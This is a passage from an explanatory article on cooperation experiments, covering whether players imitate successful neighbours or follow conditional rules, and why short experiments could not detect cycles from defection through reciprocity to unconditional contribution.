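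Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and found that much of the imitation could be coincidence. About 75 per cent of choices matched the previous action of the highest-earning player nearby. But that player had almost always defected, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating success. When they assigned players random neighbours in the analysis, the choices matched almost as often, though the difference was statistically significant.

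The choices also fit a conditional rule. When more of their neighbours had cooperated, players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again, but players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate. This is a version of the "moody" conditional cooperation in the replicator models of larger groups. None of the 400 players cooperated in every round, and only 11 defected in every round.

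The two assumptions are therefore rival explanations of the same data. If people mostly follow conditional rules, much of what looks like copying is a response to what others did. If they mostly learn from their own earnings, as Burton-Chellew and colleagues argue, they do not need role models either. Such players would behave more like those in introspection dynamics, where a small disadvantage of contributing lowers contributions without eliminating them. A direct test of the models' copying rule would have to show players each other's complete rules and average earnings, then let them adopt a rule for the next repeated game.

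### Looking for the full cycle

None of these experiments showed a population moving from defection to reciprocity, then to unconditional contribution and back to defection. They were too short. A neutral strategy that takes over a population of 16 needs an average of about 30 opportunities to copy per player, by the same formula that gives 198 for a population of 100. The students on the grid had 24 each, which would not normally be enough even for the drift from reciprocity to unconditional contribution. The studies that collected schedules over several months cover more time, but they follow separate individuals rather than a population whose members copy each other.

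People can produce cycles in simpler games, and *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) reports them in groups playing rock-paper-scissors. On average, players chose each action about a third of the time at every payoff level, so the cycling would not have been visible from the averages alone. In these cycles, players change their moves in response to recent outcomes, and no one has to copy a strategy.

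Even a long record of moves in a public goods game could miss the decisive step, a population's drift between reciprocators and unconditional contributors. Both types give in every round as long as everyone else does, so contributions might not change. To detect the drift, experimenters would have to collect contribution schedules repeatedly during the game, or occasionally add a player who defects and see who stops contributing.
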